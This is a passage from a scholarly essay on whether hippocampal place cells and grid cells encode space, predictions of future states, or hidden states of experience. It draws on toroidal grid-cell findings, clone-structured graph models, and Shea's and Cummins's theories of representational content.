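The evidence so far concerns where single cells fire. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, studied how all the cells in a module fire together. When a rat moves one lattice spacing along either of two axes, the same cells are active again. The module's activity therefore works like an old video game in which a player who leaves the screen on the right reappears on the left, and one who leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. Joining the opposite edges of that screen produces a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

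Gardner and colleagues recorded six modules in three rats, with between 65 and 149 grid cells from each module in the open box. They treated the cells' firing rates at each moment as a point in a high-dimensional space, then counted the holes in the resulting cloud of points to test its shape. A torus is one connected piece with two independent loops and one cavity. The clouds from all six modules had these features, both in the box and on a wheel-shaped track where the single-cell lattices were distorted. Cells also kept their positions on the torus, and their maps on it correlated at 0.79 on average between the box and the track, compared with 0.01 when the team shuffled the cells.

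The torus persisted in sleep, in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One module showed no torus in either stage, possibly because too few of its cells were recorded. Another showed a torus in slow-wave sleep only when the team limited the analysis to cells that fired in bursts. In five of the six modules, a cell's firing in the open box depended more closely on position on the torus than on the rat's position in the room. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the distortions arise in how the brain matches the torus to the room, and that the torus itself is unchanged.

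The eigenvector account can produce a torus, but it doesn't explain why the torus stays the same when the environment changes. As a walker goes round a ring, the sine and cosine pair traces a circle, and two such pairs can trace a torus. A wheel-shaped track has a different transition table from an open box, and nothing in the account requires two cells to keep the same relation when the table changes. Gardner and colleagues make a similar argument against models in which grid cells take their pattern from place cells, whose relations to one another do change between environments.

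The eigenvector account explained the trapezoid result by letting the table change with the walls. It loses that explanation if, as a defender could argue, the brain learns one table for open spaces in general, builds it into the wiring and reuses it everywhere. The account would then need the same pushing and pulling by walls as its rival. A fixed table for open space would also be very close to a map of space.

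Head-fixed mice provide a further test, because a mouse running on a wheel can move only forwards or backwards. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in these animals too. The transitions available to them formed a single line, so a summary of those transitions alone would need only one dimension. There is some doubt about how directly the torus reflects the lattice, because Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, found that neural oscillations play a key role in making it appear. But that finding doesn't explain why cells keep the same relations across rooms and sleep.

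### Hexagons and shifted copies

Plain eigenvectors often don't look much like grid cells. De Cothi and Barry measured their gridness, a score that is high when a pattern matches itself after being rotated by 60 degrees but not by 30 or 90. The average was −0.27 for the standard successor model and −0.28 for their boundary version. The boundary version's patterns that passed a threshold for grid cells averaged 0.37 in a square box. Carpenter and colleagues' recorded cells, also selected with a threshold, averaged 0.89.

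The small number of hexagonal patterns is less of a problem. De Cothi and Barry's statistics imply that only 14 of the 160 patterns in the square box, or about 9%, counted as hexagonal. But most entorhinal cells aren't grid cells either. Grid cells made up between 8% and 26% of the cells in Gardner and colleagues' recordings. Stachenfeld and colleagues expect their non-hexagonal patterns to match some of the other entorhinal cells.

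They also acknowledge that their account needs further constraints to produce regular hexagons. Yedidyah Dordek and colleagues had shown that similar patterns become more hexagonal if a model excludes negative values from the start, instead of cutting them off at the end. Dorrell and Whittington object that the resulting lattices fall into two groups, rotated by 30 degrees from each other, a split no one has seen in real modules. Models, including some artificial neural networks, produce a properly aligned module when they also have to path-integrate.

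A deeper problem for eigenvectors is that they provide too few shifted copies. On a ring, each wave comes in two versions, a sine and a cosine. On a straight track there is only one version, because the end squares have only one neighbour and a shifted wave does not keep its shape there. Dorrell and Whittington count only two cells per module in the eigenvector account, whereas Gardner and colleagues recorded dozens of shifted copies in every module.

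These copies are an inefficient way to identify places, because if one cell in a module can't distinguish two spots 40 centimetres apart, none of the others can either. Dorrell and Whittington show that if codes don't have to support path integration, the best ones use place cells with one field or several scattered fields. The copies make sense if the brain needs one rule for updating position that works everywhere. This is their main argument that grid cells serve path integration.

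Their account also needs extra assumptions. Path integration alone doesn't favour grid cells, since with enough neurons a simple place code would work just as well. To get several modules, the models must assume a limited number of cells, firing rates that can't be negative, and a way of reading position from combinations of cells. Even then, no single model derives all the main features of grid cells, including the direction-sensitive ones. Most of these theories predict a regular lattice in three dimensions, but grid cells in animals moving through three-dimensional space have irregularly scattered fields.

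Grid fields can also shift towards rewards. A summary of transitions could explain this if the animal spends more time near the reward, whereas a measure of distance would again need a separate influence to distort it. Experimenters could test the two accounts by training rats to circle an open box in one direction, without changing the walls or rewards, and recording whole grid modules before and after the training. If the grid depends on the rats' own transitions, it should change as the habit forms.

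## Could the cells model hidden states of experience instead?

A modeller who uses the successor representation has to choose the states before filling in the table. In the simulations of rats in rooms and on tracks, the states are locations. The modeller divides the floor into points, links neighbouring points and lets the simulated animal step between them. A cell in such a model makes predictions, but only about future places. Both sides of the dispute have so far assumed that the brain can already tell one place from another.

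That is hard for a rat, because it never senses its location directly and two corners of a box may look, smell and feel the same. *How to build a cognitive map* (Whittington, McCaffary and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem for people crossing a road, who should look right in Britain but left in Germany, even if the two roads look identical. Someone who has just read a newspaper in German can work out which way to look. Being in Germany is a latent state, because the view from the kerb doesn't reveal it but earlier observations do. The paper treats physical space as one of many sets of states that a brain could learn, along with family trees and social networks.

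### Tasks with no floor to map

In *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit*, Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017) had rats move through sound frequencies instead of a room. Each rat pushed a joystick to make a tone rise from 2 kilohertz, and got water if it let go when the tone was between 15 and 22 kilohertz. The tone rose faster on some trials than on others, so a rat that only timed its release would often have missed. The nine rats let go in the target range on about 71% of trials.

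The tone task affected the firing of 40% of the 2,208 cells recorded in CA1 and 51% of the 1,164 recorded in the entorhinal cortex. Some cells fired around one frequency whether the tone reached it quickly or slowly, much as a place cell fires at one spot on a track. Their firing depended on the task as well as the sound. When the team played the same tones to rats that weren't doing the task, 1.7% of 295 CA1 cells responded, compared with 31.1% during the task. The task also affected the firing of about a quarter of place cells and a third of grid cells. Aronov and colleagues suggest that these cells can represent any continuous quantity that matters to the animal, and that location is only one example.

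Only a small minority of cells were tuned to a frequency, though. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* puts them at 5.5% of CA1 cells and 9.4% of entorhinal cells, and counts the experiment among those that ignored location. Aronov and colleagues had partly addressed this problem. Their first three rats sometimes moved their heads while using the joystick, so they made the other six keep their noses in a port. But the task may still not be entirely free of space, because higher tones are implicitly associated with higher positions, as *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features* points out.

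The tone task has the same ambiguity as an open room. The tone could only rise, so similar frequencies came close together in the sequence. Changing the speed of the rise changed when each frequency occurred, but not the order of the frequencies. A cell that fired at 8 kilohertz could represent that pitch or a stage in a familiar series of events.

In *Statistical learning of temporal community structure in the hippocampus*, Schapiro, Turk-Browne and colleagues (2016) showed people a stream of abstract pictures that had no positions in space. The order of the pictures followed a graph with three clusters of five. Each picture had four equally likely successors, yet hippocampal activity was more similar for pictures in the same cluster.

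The successor representation explains this well. A picture at the edge of its cluster has three possible successors inside the cluster and one outside, each with a probability of one quarter. With a discount factor of 0.8, the expected number of visits is 0.611 for each successor inside and 0.389 for the one outside. The picture at the cluster's other edge can never come next, yet its expected number of visits is also 0.389, because the sequence tends to stay in a cluster for a while.

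*Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* reports a similar effect in single neurons, recorded in patients with electrodes implanted for clinical reasons. As the patients watched a sequence of pictures, the neurons' activity came to resemble the graph underlying the sequence and also reflected which pictures were likely to come next. Here too, the structure is hard to separate from the predictions that follow from it.

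*An event map of memory space in the hippocampus* (Deuker, Bellmund and colleagues, 2016) separated distance from travel time. Its 26 participants walked the same route through a virtual city 14 times and found 16 objects. At three points, a teleporter took them instantly to a distant part of the city, so two objects could be far apart in the city but only moments apart on the route. Before and after the walk, participants viewed the objects in a brain scanner, in random order on a black background. They later judged how far apart each pair had been in space and in time.

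After the walk, hippocampal activity had become more similar for objects that participants remembered as close together in space or in time. In 14 participants the two kinds of judgement were correlated, so the team removed the influence of each in turn. Both effects remained, although the effect of time was much weaker (p = 0.041) than that of space (p = 0.0005). Neither distance nor travel time alone explained the change. But a scanner measures the combined activity of many neurons, so some cells may have followed distance and others time.

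These experiments make it hard to maintain that the hippocampus represents only space. They don't show what its cells model when a rat is in a room, because the same cells could model different things in different tasks. In Aronov and colleagues' recordings, how strongly a cell took part in the tone task was almost unrelated to how spatial its firing was when the rat foraged. To challenge the spatial map, a theory of hidden states has to explain how place fields arise in an ordinary room, where the spatial account is most convincing.

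### Several copies of one observation

*Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) proposes a model that learns its own states. The model has several hidden states, called clones, for each observation. All the clones of an observation respond to it, but each comes to represent it in a different context.

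Suppose the ring of four rooms has white walls in A and C, blue walls in B and green walls in D. A walker that always goes clockwise from A sees white, blue, white, green on each lap. A model with one state per colour learns that white leads to blue half the time and to green half the time. Each lap includes two of these uncertain steps, so the model gives the true sequence a probability of one quarter for one lap and less than one in a million for ten. If the model has two clones of white, one can follow green and lead to blue while the other follows blue and leads to green, which gives every lap a probability of 1.

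The model learns how to divide up the white rooms from the recorded sequence. It starts with a fixed number of clones for each colour and random links between them, then repeats two steps. First, it uses its current links to estimate which clone was active at each moment of the sequence. Then it resets the links to match the estimated transitions. This method, called expectation maximization, never lowers the probability that the model assigns to the recorded sequence. Clones that start out slightly better suited to one context gradually specialise in it.

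If the walker can turn round, the model also needs a record of its moves. Each move is just a number to the model, which doesn't know that move 0 means clockwise and move 1 anticlockwise. The activity of a clone $z'$ at step $n$, written $r_n(z')$, is the probability that the walker is in that hidden state, given everything it has seen and done so far. For clones of the present observation,

$$r_n(z')\propto\sum_z P(z',a_{n-1}\mid z)\,r_{n-1}(z),$$

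and for all other clones it is zero. Here $a_{n-1}$ is the walker's last move, and $P(z',a\mid z)$ is the probability that a walker in state $z$ makes move $a$ and ends up in $z'$. The activities are scaled to add up to 1.

A walker that starts in a white room can't tell which one it is in, so both clones of white have an activity of 0.5. If it makes move 0 and sees blue, it must have started in A and now be in B. If it makes move 0 again, it sees white, but only the clone for C is active, although the view is the same as at the start. The four hidden states form a ring, and the correct moves link each one to its neighbours. This ring is a map of the rooms, which the model learned without receiving locations as input.

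The method works on a larger scale too. George, Rikhye and colleagues simulated a room with 48 locations but only four colours, and recorded a random walk of 50,000 steps. The model recovered the room's layout, with a few redundant states. It also learned an empty room of six by eight squares, where only the squares near the walls looked distinctive. In an empty nine-by-eleven room, it learned the edges well but failed to distinguish some locations in the middle, where long stretches of the walk looked the same.

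In *Space is a latent sequence*, Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022) gave the model a first-person view that changed as the simulated animal turned. The model learned four hidden states for each location, one for each direction the animal could face. The clone model can therefore learn from experience the kind of distinction that a modeller had to add by hand to the successor theory for Mehta's track.

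### Is a place field only a convenience?

An experimenter can compute a clone's place field the same way as a neuron's. But the simulated animal doesn't know its position, so it couldn't do this calculation. Raju and colleagues therefore call the idea that a clone responds to a location "purely an interpretive convenience for the experimenter". In their view, the clone responds to the sequence of observations that led up to the present one. Plotting its activity on a floor plan hides that sequence and creates puzzles that researchers try to solve by proposing new types of spatial cell.

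Raju and colleagues apply this to O'Keefe and Burgess's stretched boxes. The clone model explains the split fields much as the boundary vector model does, but it also predicts that the left part of the field will be stronger when the animal comes from the left wall, and the right part when it comes from the right. They say O'Keefe and Burgess saw this dependence on direction in their rats. Inputs that depend only on the walls' positions can't explain it.

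The model and the successor representation explain the locked-door experiment differently. In that experiment, Duvelle and colleagues found almost no change in place fields. Under the successor representation, locking the door between rooms A and B should reduce the firing of B's cell in room A. In the clone model, the clone for B is inactive in room A whether or not the door is locked, because a clone's activity represents only how likely the animal is to be in that state now. The links between clones encode expectations about what comes next.

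Raju and colleagues trained the model on a random walk through four connected rooms, then changed its links to match a locked door or a set of one-way doors. This changed the routes the model planned but not its place fields. A visible barrier affects the model's place fields more because it changes the view and blocks some of the sequences that normally activate nearby clones. The model can therefore explain why place fields change near barriers but not near locked doors.

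This account has some gaps. The researchers changed the links by hand, so the simulation doesn't show how a rat learns that a door is locked. They also gave each simulated room its own visual cues, whereas the real boxes were identical. More importantly, a spatial map that stores routes separately from places would make the same prediction. The locked doors are evidence against the successor representation in CA1, but they don't favour hidden states over a map of space.

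The argument that place fields are only a convenience is also weaker than it sounds. A cell could model a place even if the animal couldn't compute the cell's place field, just as a fuel gauge measures fuel even though nothing in the car can plot the needle's position against the level in the tank.

### Two corridors that look almost the same

In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) tested whether real cells learn to respond differently to identical sights. Eleven mice with their heads fixed ran through a virtual corridor 230 centimetres long. On some trials, water was available in a near zone, 130 centimetres from the start, and on others in a far zone, at 180 centimetres. A pattern on the walls early in the corridor showed which kind of trial it was, and the two versions looked the same everywhere else. Each version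 also had four plain grey stretches that looked alike.

The team followed an average of nearly 4,000 CA1 cells per mouse over days or weeks. In the first sessions, activity depended largely on what the mouse could see, so the grey stretches produced similar patterns, but these soon became distinct. Activity just before the far zone then began to differ between the two kinds of trial, and activity just before the near zone usually did so later. By the end, many cells fired strongly at a position on one kind of trial and weakly or not at all on the other, even though the mouse had run the same distance and was looking at the same walls. Sun and colleagues compare the result to a state machine, a set of distinct states with rules for moving between them.

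They also trained several computer models on the same sequence of sights. Most of the networks learned to predict the next sight accurately, but only some developed separate patterns of activity for the two kinds of trial.

| Model | Final patterns as separate as in mice? | Same order of learning as in mice? |
|---|---|---|
| Clone-structured graph | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrent network with softmax units, which compete to be active | Yes | No |
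| Spiking network with a local, timing-based learning rule | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network with rectified linear or sigmoid units | No | – |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with a longer memory) | Only with an added penalty for similar patterns | – |
| Transformer | No | – |

Accurate prediction therefore doesn't require separate states. A network can predict the next sight by adding a small signal for the kind of trial to activity that is otherwise the same in both kinds. The clone model has to use different states because each state has only one set of predictions about what follows. The model's match with the order of learning is more impressive, since two other models reached similar final patterns by a different path. But that order is an average across mice, some of which learned differently, and Sun and colleagues say it still needs a fuller explanation.

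In three trained mice, the team occasionally lengthened the corridor by adding grey wall before the near zone. On near trials, cells that normally fired just before the near zone kept firing through the added stretch. On far trials, activity in the same stretch switched to the pattern that normally came just before the far zone, then jumped back when the near zone appeared. The added stretch had the same appearance and length on both kinds of trial, so distance along the corridor can't explain the difference. The cells' activity fits a guess about which part of the task the mouse had reached.

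A defender of the spatial map could reply that the mice had learned about two corridors and that the cells mapped each one separately. Bingman (2025), in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*, points out that place cells have seemed since the 1990s to respond to more than position, but separate maps for separate corridors would still be maps of space. This reply has trouble explaining activity at the ends of the corridors. By then, the mouse had seen the pattern on the wall and collected its water, which gave it enough information to tell which corridor it was in, yet in most mice activity there remained similar on the two kinds of trial. Two separate maps should stay separate to the end, whereas the best set of predictive states would merge there, since the next trial was equally likely to be of either kind. Alternatively, the mice may have lost track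 of which corridor they were in once they had drunk.

### When the hidden state is a place

When a rat is alone in a box where nothing changes, what it sees next depends only on where it is, which way it is facing and how it moves. The hidden states that best predict its experience are therefore positions and headings, and the links between them follow the layout of the box. Raju and colleagues themselves write that the clones "come to represent variables like locations and heading".

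Someone who believes in the spatial map can accept all of this. On this view, the clone model explains how an animal that never senses its location could acquire a map of space. A model learned from sequences can still be a model of space, just as a geologist's diagram can show layers of rock inferred from the timing of echoes. The learned graph also contains enough information to work out distances. If every forward step covers the same length, counting steps and turns gives the distance and direction between any two states. In this simple case, the hidden states are the places, so the third candidate isn't a rival to the first.

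A map of places and a model of hidden states differ when one place corresponds to several states. Whittington and colleagues describe rats that had to alternate left and right turns at the end of a corridor. Some cells, called splitter cells, fired in the corridor mainly before turns in one direction. Raju and colleagues discuss a task in which an animal has to run several laps of a looped track for a reward. Some cells fire at one spot on the track, but more strongly on a particular lap. Their model learns to distinguish the laps without any marker between them.

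A spatial theory can account for these cells if the animal has a different map, or a note on the same map, for each context. Many of the lap cells keep the same firing position on every lap, which fits a note on a single map. But proponents of the spatial theory then have to define what counts as a different context. If they define it by what the animal needs to know to predict what comes next, their theory now includes the main idea of the rival theory.

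Several places can also share one state. In the middle of a large empty room, the clone model often uses a single clone for neighbouring spots because the sequences leading to them look alike. This produces wide place fields in the middle and narrow ones near the walls, as researchers have also recorded in animals. The boundary vector model predicts the same pattern because its inputs become less precise farther from a wall. Changing the floor would better distinguish the two models. Raju and colleagues predict wider fields on a checkerboard floor, where views repeat, than on a floor with a random pattern. A model with inputs only from the walls predicts no difference.

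In one case, the clone model merged places that real rats keep apart. When two identical rooms face opposite directions, rats' place cells fire differently in each, probably because the rats keep their sense of direction as they move between them. The model's place fields repeated in both rooms until the researchers either retrained it with an asymmetric connection between the rooms or gave it a signal for direction. So the brain probably starts with some spatial information rather than learning its hidden states from sights and moves alone.

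Bakermans and colleagues object that models which learn how states are connected by observing transitions often need a great deal of experience. They propose that the hippocampus builds its states from codes the cortex already has for position, walls, objects and rewards, so an animal could have a useful map of a new room almost at once. If they are right, the cells represent states of experience, but many of those states are made of spatial parts.

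The clone model can also reuse what it has learned. After training in one room, Raju and colleagues' model travelled only round the edge of a new room with the same layout, and it could then plan shortcuts across the middle, where it had never been. A graph learned on an open floor might help explain the sweeps off the edge of a raised track, but such a graph would already be very close to a map of space.

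Suppose two rooms are identical and the rat never gets any evidence about which one it is in. A single set of states for both would predict its experience perfectly, but it would be wrong as a map of the building because it would show one room where there are two. Whether the cells misrepresent anything depends on whether their target is the building or the rat's experience, and recording more of their activity wouldn't tell us which.

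## What would make one domain rather than another the target?

If a rat has one set of cells for two identical rooms, we can't tell from the match between the cells and the world whether their target is the building or the rat's own experience, because a structure that matches one domain also matches every other domain of the same form. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, in *Similarity-Based Cognition*, give the example of a street map of Sydney that also happens to match the layout of New York, though perhaps less closely. The lines on the paper don't determine which city it is a map of.

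The problem gets worse if we can choose the relations freely. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, considers a group of macaques ranked by dominance. If we arbitrarily pair each macaque with a different neuron, and define one neuron as "above" another whenever its macaque outranks the other's, the neurons match the hierarchy perfectly, but only because of how we defined the relation. In the same way, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London matched the towns and rivers of India long before the Survey of India mapped them. The surveyors' achievement was to match distance on paper, which people can easily use, with distance on the ground, which mattered to the colonial government.

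### Use and success

Shea therefore asks what the system does with the match. His first condition is that later processing must be systematically sensitive to the internal relation, so that the relation has the same kind of effect whichever pair of items it holds between. The alarm calls of vervet monkeys don't meet this condition. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and we can define a relation among the calls that matches how high off the ground each predator usually is. But a monkey that hears the eagle call reacts to that call alone and doesn't compare it with the others, so the relation has no effect on how the monkey responds.

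Brains may contain unused matches too. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Artiga points out that this arrangement may exist only to save energy, by keeping strongly connected cells close together. If so, we could move the cells around without affecting vision, as long as each one kept its connections.

The second condition is that the outside relation must matter to the system's tasks. For Shea, a task is an outcome that the system produces robustly, from different starting points and despite disturbances. Evolution, learning from feedback or a contribution to the organism's survival must also have stabilised that outcome. A rat's return to a spot where it once found food is such a task, because the rat can get there by several routes and finding the food taught it to go back.

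These two conditions only make a match usable. To determine which domain is the target, the match must also help explain how the system succeeds at its tasks, and do so directly rather than through its correlation with something else. Such a match is an exploited correspondence, which Shea calls an "unmediated explanatory structural correspondence".

Artiga doubts that exploited correspondences set maps apart. Suppose a child paints all the flowers in her father's garden pink, and the local bees learn to associate pink with nectar. Once the paint has gone, they will do worse than bees that learned to associate yellow with nectar in a field of sunflowers. The strength of the association in a bee's brain is useful when it matches a lasting connection in the world, so even this simple learning seems to exploit a correspondence. Shea's first condition probably excludes it, since nothing else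 in the bee's brain has to respond to the strength of the association, but without that condition it would seem to qualify.

### The rat's map

On Shea's account, place fields alone do not make up a map. A rat could learn to press a lever whenever the cell for the top-right corner fires. It would then be using the correlation between one cell and one place, but no relation among cells.

The relevant relation is co-firing, the tendency of one place cell to activate another. While a rat rests, its place cells replay sequences that depend on co-firing, and some of these trace a route the rat is about to take, often towards food. Shea supposes, for simplicity, that the rat activates several sequences leading to the food and follows the quickest one. On that assumption, co-firing meets both conditions, because it affects which route the rat chooses, and the distances between places affect how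 soon the rat gets its food. Shea concludes that co-firing between two cells represents that their places are close together.

The individual cells get their places differently, from the correlation between their firing and the rat's location as it moves. However, a cell that had never fired during a run could still stand for a place because of its links to other cells, as an unlabelled dot on a paper map represents a particular town because of its position among the labelled dots.

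On this account, it doesn't matter how the match arose. Shea allows that even an accidental match could come to be exploited. So if the cells learned their links from the order in which the rat visited places, that order isn't automatically their target. Williams is right that a match with one domain can be a side effect of a match with another, but the rat can still come to rely on it.

Closeness of fit doesn't settle which domain is the target either. Suppose co-firing matched differences in light intensity between places more accurately than it matched distances. Distance would still be the better candidate, because light intensity could help explain how the rat finds short routes only through its correlation with location. The same argument counts against the idea that the cells model upcoming sights, at least when the task is to reach food, because whether the rat eats depends on where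 it ends up and not on what it saw on the way.

### Distance or possible moves?

Shea's example is set in an open arena, so it doesn't separate distance from possible moves. But he offers a rough test that can. For each candidate, we ask how much the animal's success would change if co-firing matched that candidate more or less closely. The best candidate is the one for which the closeness of the match affects success most.

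Suppose the door between A and B is permanently locked in the earlier ring of four rooms, arranged two by two. The cells for A and B are still linked because the rooms are side by side. Suppose also that the rat plans each trip by following the fewest links among its cells and chooses at random when two routes tie. Of the twelve possible trips from one room to another, the rat always runs into the locked door on the two between A and B. It does so half the time on the four between opposite corners, because one of the two equally short routes goes through that door. The rat therefore fails on an average of four trips in twelve. Deleting the link between the cells for A and B makes co-firing a worse match for distance, but the rat then never runs into the locked door.

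Possible moves are therefore the better candidate in this maze. Length still matters, since a rat that knew only which moves were permitted couldn't tell which of two open corridors was shorter. The distance it has to run along open routes is the relation that best explains its success.

The target is harder to identify for a rat that has lived only in an open box. Shea holds that causal explanations leave out background conditions. A frog catches flies partly because gravity is normal, but no one concludes that its brain represents gravity. For the rat in the box, the clear floor is a background condition, so straight-line distance explains its success. But its ancestors had to get around rocks and roots, so clear ground was not a background condition for them. The answer may depend on whether we explain the rat's success by its own learning or by its ancestors'.

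Transitions that depend on the rat's habits do poorly on this test. On the toy track, the animal that usually ran right greatly undervalued food just behind it. If co-firing matched the animal's habits more closely, the animal would choose worse routes. But habits do matter for estimating how much food the animal will get if it keeps behaving as usual. If rats rely on such estimates, as Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest, expected visits would explain their success. The same cells could then have one target in planning and another in evaluation.

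Planning doesn't have to involve space. Shea describes experiments by Quentin Huys and colleagues in which people moved among six boxes by pressing a left or right button, and won or lost money with each press. From box 1, for instance, left won 140 pence and right won 20. The participants never saw a diagram of the boxes and had to learn which moves led where. Their choices suggested that they searched ahead through sequences of moves, but they tended to abandon any sequence that began with a loss of 70 pence, even if it was the best one overall. The task had no distances to represent, so if brain states for the boxes activate one another in the order of the possible moves, their target is which box leads to which. Shea says this is only a possible account, since the neural details are unclear.

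In Widloski and Foster's recordings, replay went around new barriers while many place fields stayed the same. If rats use replay to choose routes, then on Shea's account place cells stand for places and the links between them stand for open routes, so each side of the dispute would be right about part of the system.

Hidden states are the better candidate for the target when position alone can't explain a rat's success at a task. If a rat that has to run several laps uses its lap cells to anticipate the reward, those cells represent a stage of the task as well as a place. A rat foraging in an unchanging box has no such stages to tell apart.

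### How a map can be wrong

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), the philosopher Robert Cummins distinguished a representation's target, which is what a system uses it to model, from what the representation actually fits. An error is a mismatch between the two. If the target were whatever the representation matched best, the representation could hardly ever be wrong.

Cummins illustrated the use of structure with a driverless car that steers by a slotted card. As the car moves, cogs on its rear axle pull the card past a pin that follows the slot. Where the slot bends right, the pin turns the wheels right. If the bends in the slot match those in the track, the car gets round without hitting the sides. If we put the car on a different track, the card still fits the first track, but the car is now using it to steer round the second and will crash.

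A rat that runs to a newly locked door is in a similar position, but whether its map is wrong depends on the target. If the target is the routes open today, the map is wrong because it fits yesterday's maze. If the target is where the rooms are, the map is correct and the rat is wrong only about the lock. On the predictive hypothesis, the map accurately summarises what has happened so far but is wrong about what will happen next.

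By Shea's standard, the stable place fields in the locked-door experiment by Duvelle and colleagues favour places as the target. The fields needed no correction if they model where places are. If they model expected visits, they stayed wrong for two sessions while the rats' behaviour adapted, and a match that fails while the animal keeps succeeding is a poor explanation of its success.

### Does exploiting a similarity amount to content?

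Segundo-Ortin and Hutto accept that brains exploit structural similarities but deny that this is enough for content, meaning representation that can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. The height of the tide varies with the position of the Moon, and we can use it to make true or false statements about the Moon, but the tide itself isn't a statement. They also argue that a system can detect and correct mismatches without content. In their example, a system tries keys in a lock and moves on to the next whenever one won't turn, responding to a bad fit without representing anything about the lock.

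Shea answers that content is justified by what it explains. Correct representation explains why the rat reaches the food, and misrepresentation explains why it ends up at a locked door. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto could reply that a good or bad fit between brain and maze explains both just as well. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (Lee and Calder, 2023) separates the question of why we should think a structure is about anything at all from the question of why it is about one thing and not another. The place-cell dispute is mostly about the second question. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto allow that an account based on biological function can explain why organisms target some aspects of the world and not others. Someone who rejects content can still ask whether evolution and learning fitted the cells to distances or to transitions, just as we can ask which lock a key was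 cut for.

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto have another objection that is more serious for Shea. They doubt the evidence shows that rats use sequences of place cells to choose routes, as his argument requires. In a 2007 experiment by Johnson and Redish, rats often paused at the last fork in a maze, where a wrong turn meant running about three metres before they could try again. Place cells for one arm fired in sequence, and then those for the other arm did. In a 2013 experiment by Pfeiffer and Foster, rats searched for food among 36 locations in a two-metre-square arena. Between searches they returned to a home location, which changed daily. When a rat paused before setting off, the sequences predicted the path it was about to take.

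But planning also requires the brain to evaluate the routes and act on the result, and no one had shown how or where it does so. Johnson and Redish made the same point about their own findings. Vollan and colleagues' recordings are also a reason for caution about the maze result, because they show alternating sweeps even where a rat has no choice to make. Pfeiffer and Foster's result is better evidence because the sequences matched the route the rat then took, but it is still a correlation. If rats don't choose routes in this way, they don't exploit co-firing for planning, and Shea's argument for its target fails.

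### Is content only a gloss?

*Investigating neural representations* (Bechtel, 2014) describes the philosopher Frances Egan's view that the theory of a cognitive system specifies the mathematical function the system computes. On her view, a description of what the system's states are about is only a gloss, which researchers add to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain. This is attractive for the long, straight track, where distance and expected visits are interchangeable, so the same firing has two glosses. A researcher interested in navigation might talk about distance, and one interested in reward might talk about expected visits, without disagreeing about the cells.

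Even on Egan's view, the dispute is not just about words, because the spatial and predictive hypotheses differ on a mathematical question, whether the animal's habits affect what the cells compute. There is also a case for giving content a larger role than Egan does. Bechtel cites Oron Shagrir's argument that we need to know what internal states represent to explain why a computation suits its task. For example, to explain why $M$ would help a rat find food, we have to add to its formula the fact that its entries correspond to visits to real places.

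Bechtel replies to Egan that claims about representation guide research from the start. Once researchers supposed that certain cells represented places, they could ask where that information came from and how other parts of the brain used it. Their search led to grid cells, boundary cells and head-direction cells, which fire when the animal's head points in a particular direction. Bechtel argues that researchers couldn't have formed such hypotheses without an initial idea of what the cells represent, even though they may later revise it.

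This is a good argument against treating content as an afterthought, but it doesn't show which content is right, because rival hypotheses can both be productive. The spatial hypothesis led Burgess and Lever to boundary vector cells, and the predictive hypothesis gives us a reason to study what place cells do when someone locks a door.

### Who reads the map?

In *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?*, Guest and Martin think that cognitive maps explain much less than researchers suppose. The title comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that a recipe for cake can't list a cake as an ingredient, not even a small one. A printed map helps only someone who can read it. If we explain navigation by a map in the head, we still have to explain what reads the map. A reader that already knew how to navigate would be the small cake, because it would have the ability we were trying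 to explain.

Guest and Martin argue that researchers supply the missing intelligence themselves. The researchers choose features of the task, such as the animal's location, find that neural activity correlates with them, and then treat those features as what the brain represents. In Guest and Martin's view, "cognitive map" is either a name for the ability that needs explaining or another term for the hippocampus and nearby areas, and neither use provides a mechanism.

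Lee and Calder discuss a standard reply to worries about inner readers, which explains an intelligent ability by parts that are each less intelligent than the whole, until we reach parts that need no intelligence. Models of route-finding show how this could work. In most of the models Shea cites, activity starts at the cell for the food's location and spreads through the links between cells. Suppose the food is in room B, the rat is in A, and there is no link across the locked door. Activity spreads from B's cell to C's, then to D's, then to A's. The rat only has to head for D, the room whose cell activated A's cell. It can then repeat the process from there without any part of it having to understand a map.

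This answers the charge of regress, but it doesn't show that rats work this way. Guest and Martin are right that a floor plan reconstructed from recordings isn't evidence of such a mechanism. Their warning also applies to the predictive theory. Researchers who find firing that resembles $M$ have calculated $M$ themselves from the rat's movements or an assumed policy, and the rat's brain may not use the resemblance.

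### Missing evidence and missing facts

In some cases, we can't identify the target because we lack evidence. We don't know whether rats choose routes by comparing sequences of place cells, or whether later brain areas weight the cells' firing by reward. Both questions have answers, which could favour one target over another.

In other cases, we could know everything about an animal's brain, behaviour and history and still be unable to choose between descriptions of what its cells represent. Shea's example is a frog with cells that trigger a tongue strike when a fly passes. The cells don't represent "little black thing", because being small and black isn't what made flies worth catching. But "fly" and "flying nutritious object" explain equally well why the strike evolved, and nothing else in this simple system favours one over the other. Shea accepts that the content is indeterminate between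 the two, and doesn't consider this a fault in his theory.

It can be hard to tell whether we lack evidence or there is no fact to find. On the long, straight track, place cells alone can't settle whether they represent distance or expected visits, but how the rest of the brain uses their activity might. Shea discusses a system in the prefrontal cortex that judges the main colour of a display of dots. One signal could mean either that most of the dots are red or that the overall colour density is mainly red. Another signal, which registers the rule for getting a reward, is ambiguous in the same way. The two signals explain the system's success only if we interpret both as being about the number of dots or both as being about density. Similarly, if we found a process that used place-cell activity to pick the shortest run, this would support the distance interpretation, while a process that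 multiplied the activity by reward would support the expected-visits interpretation.

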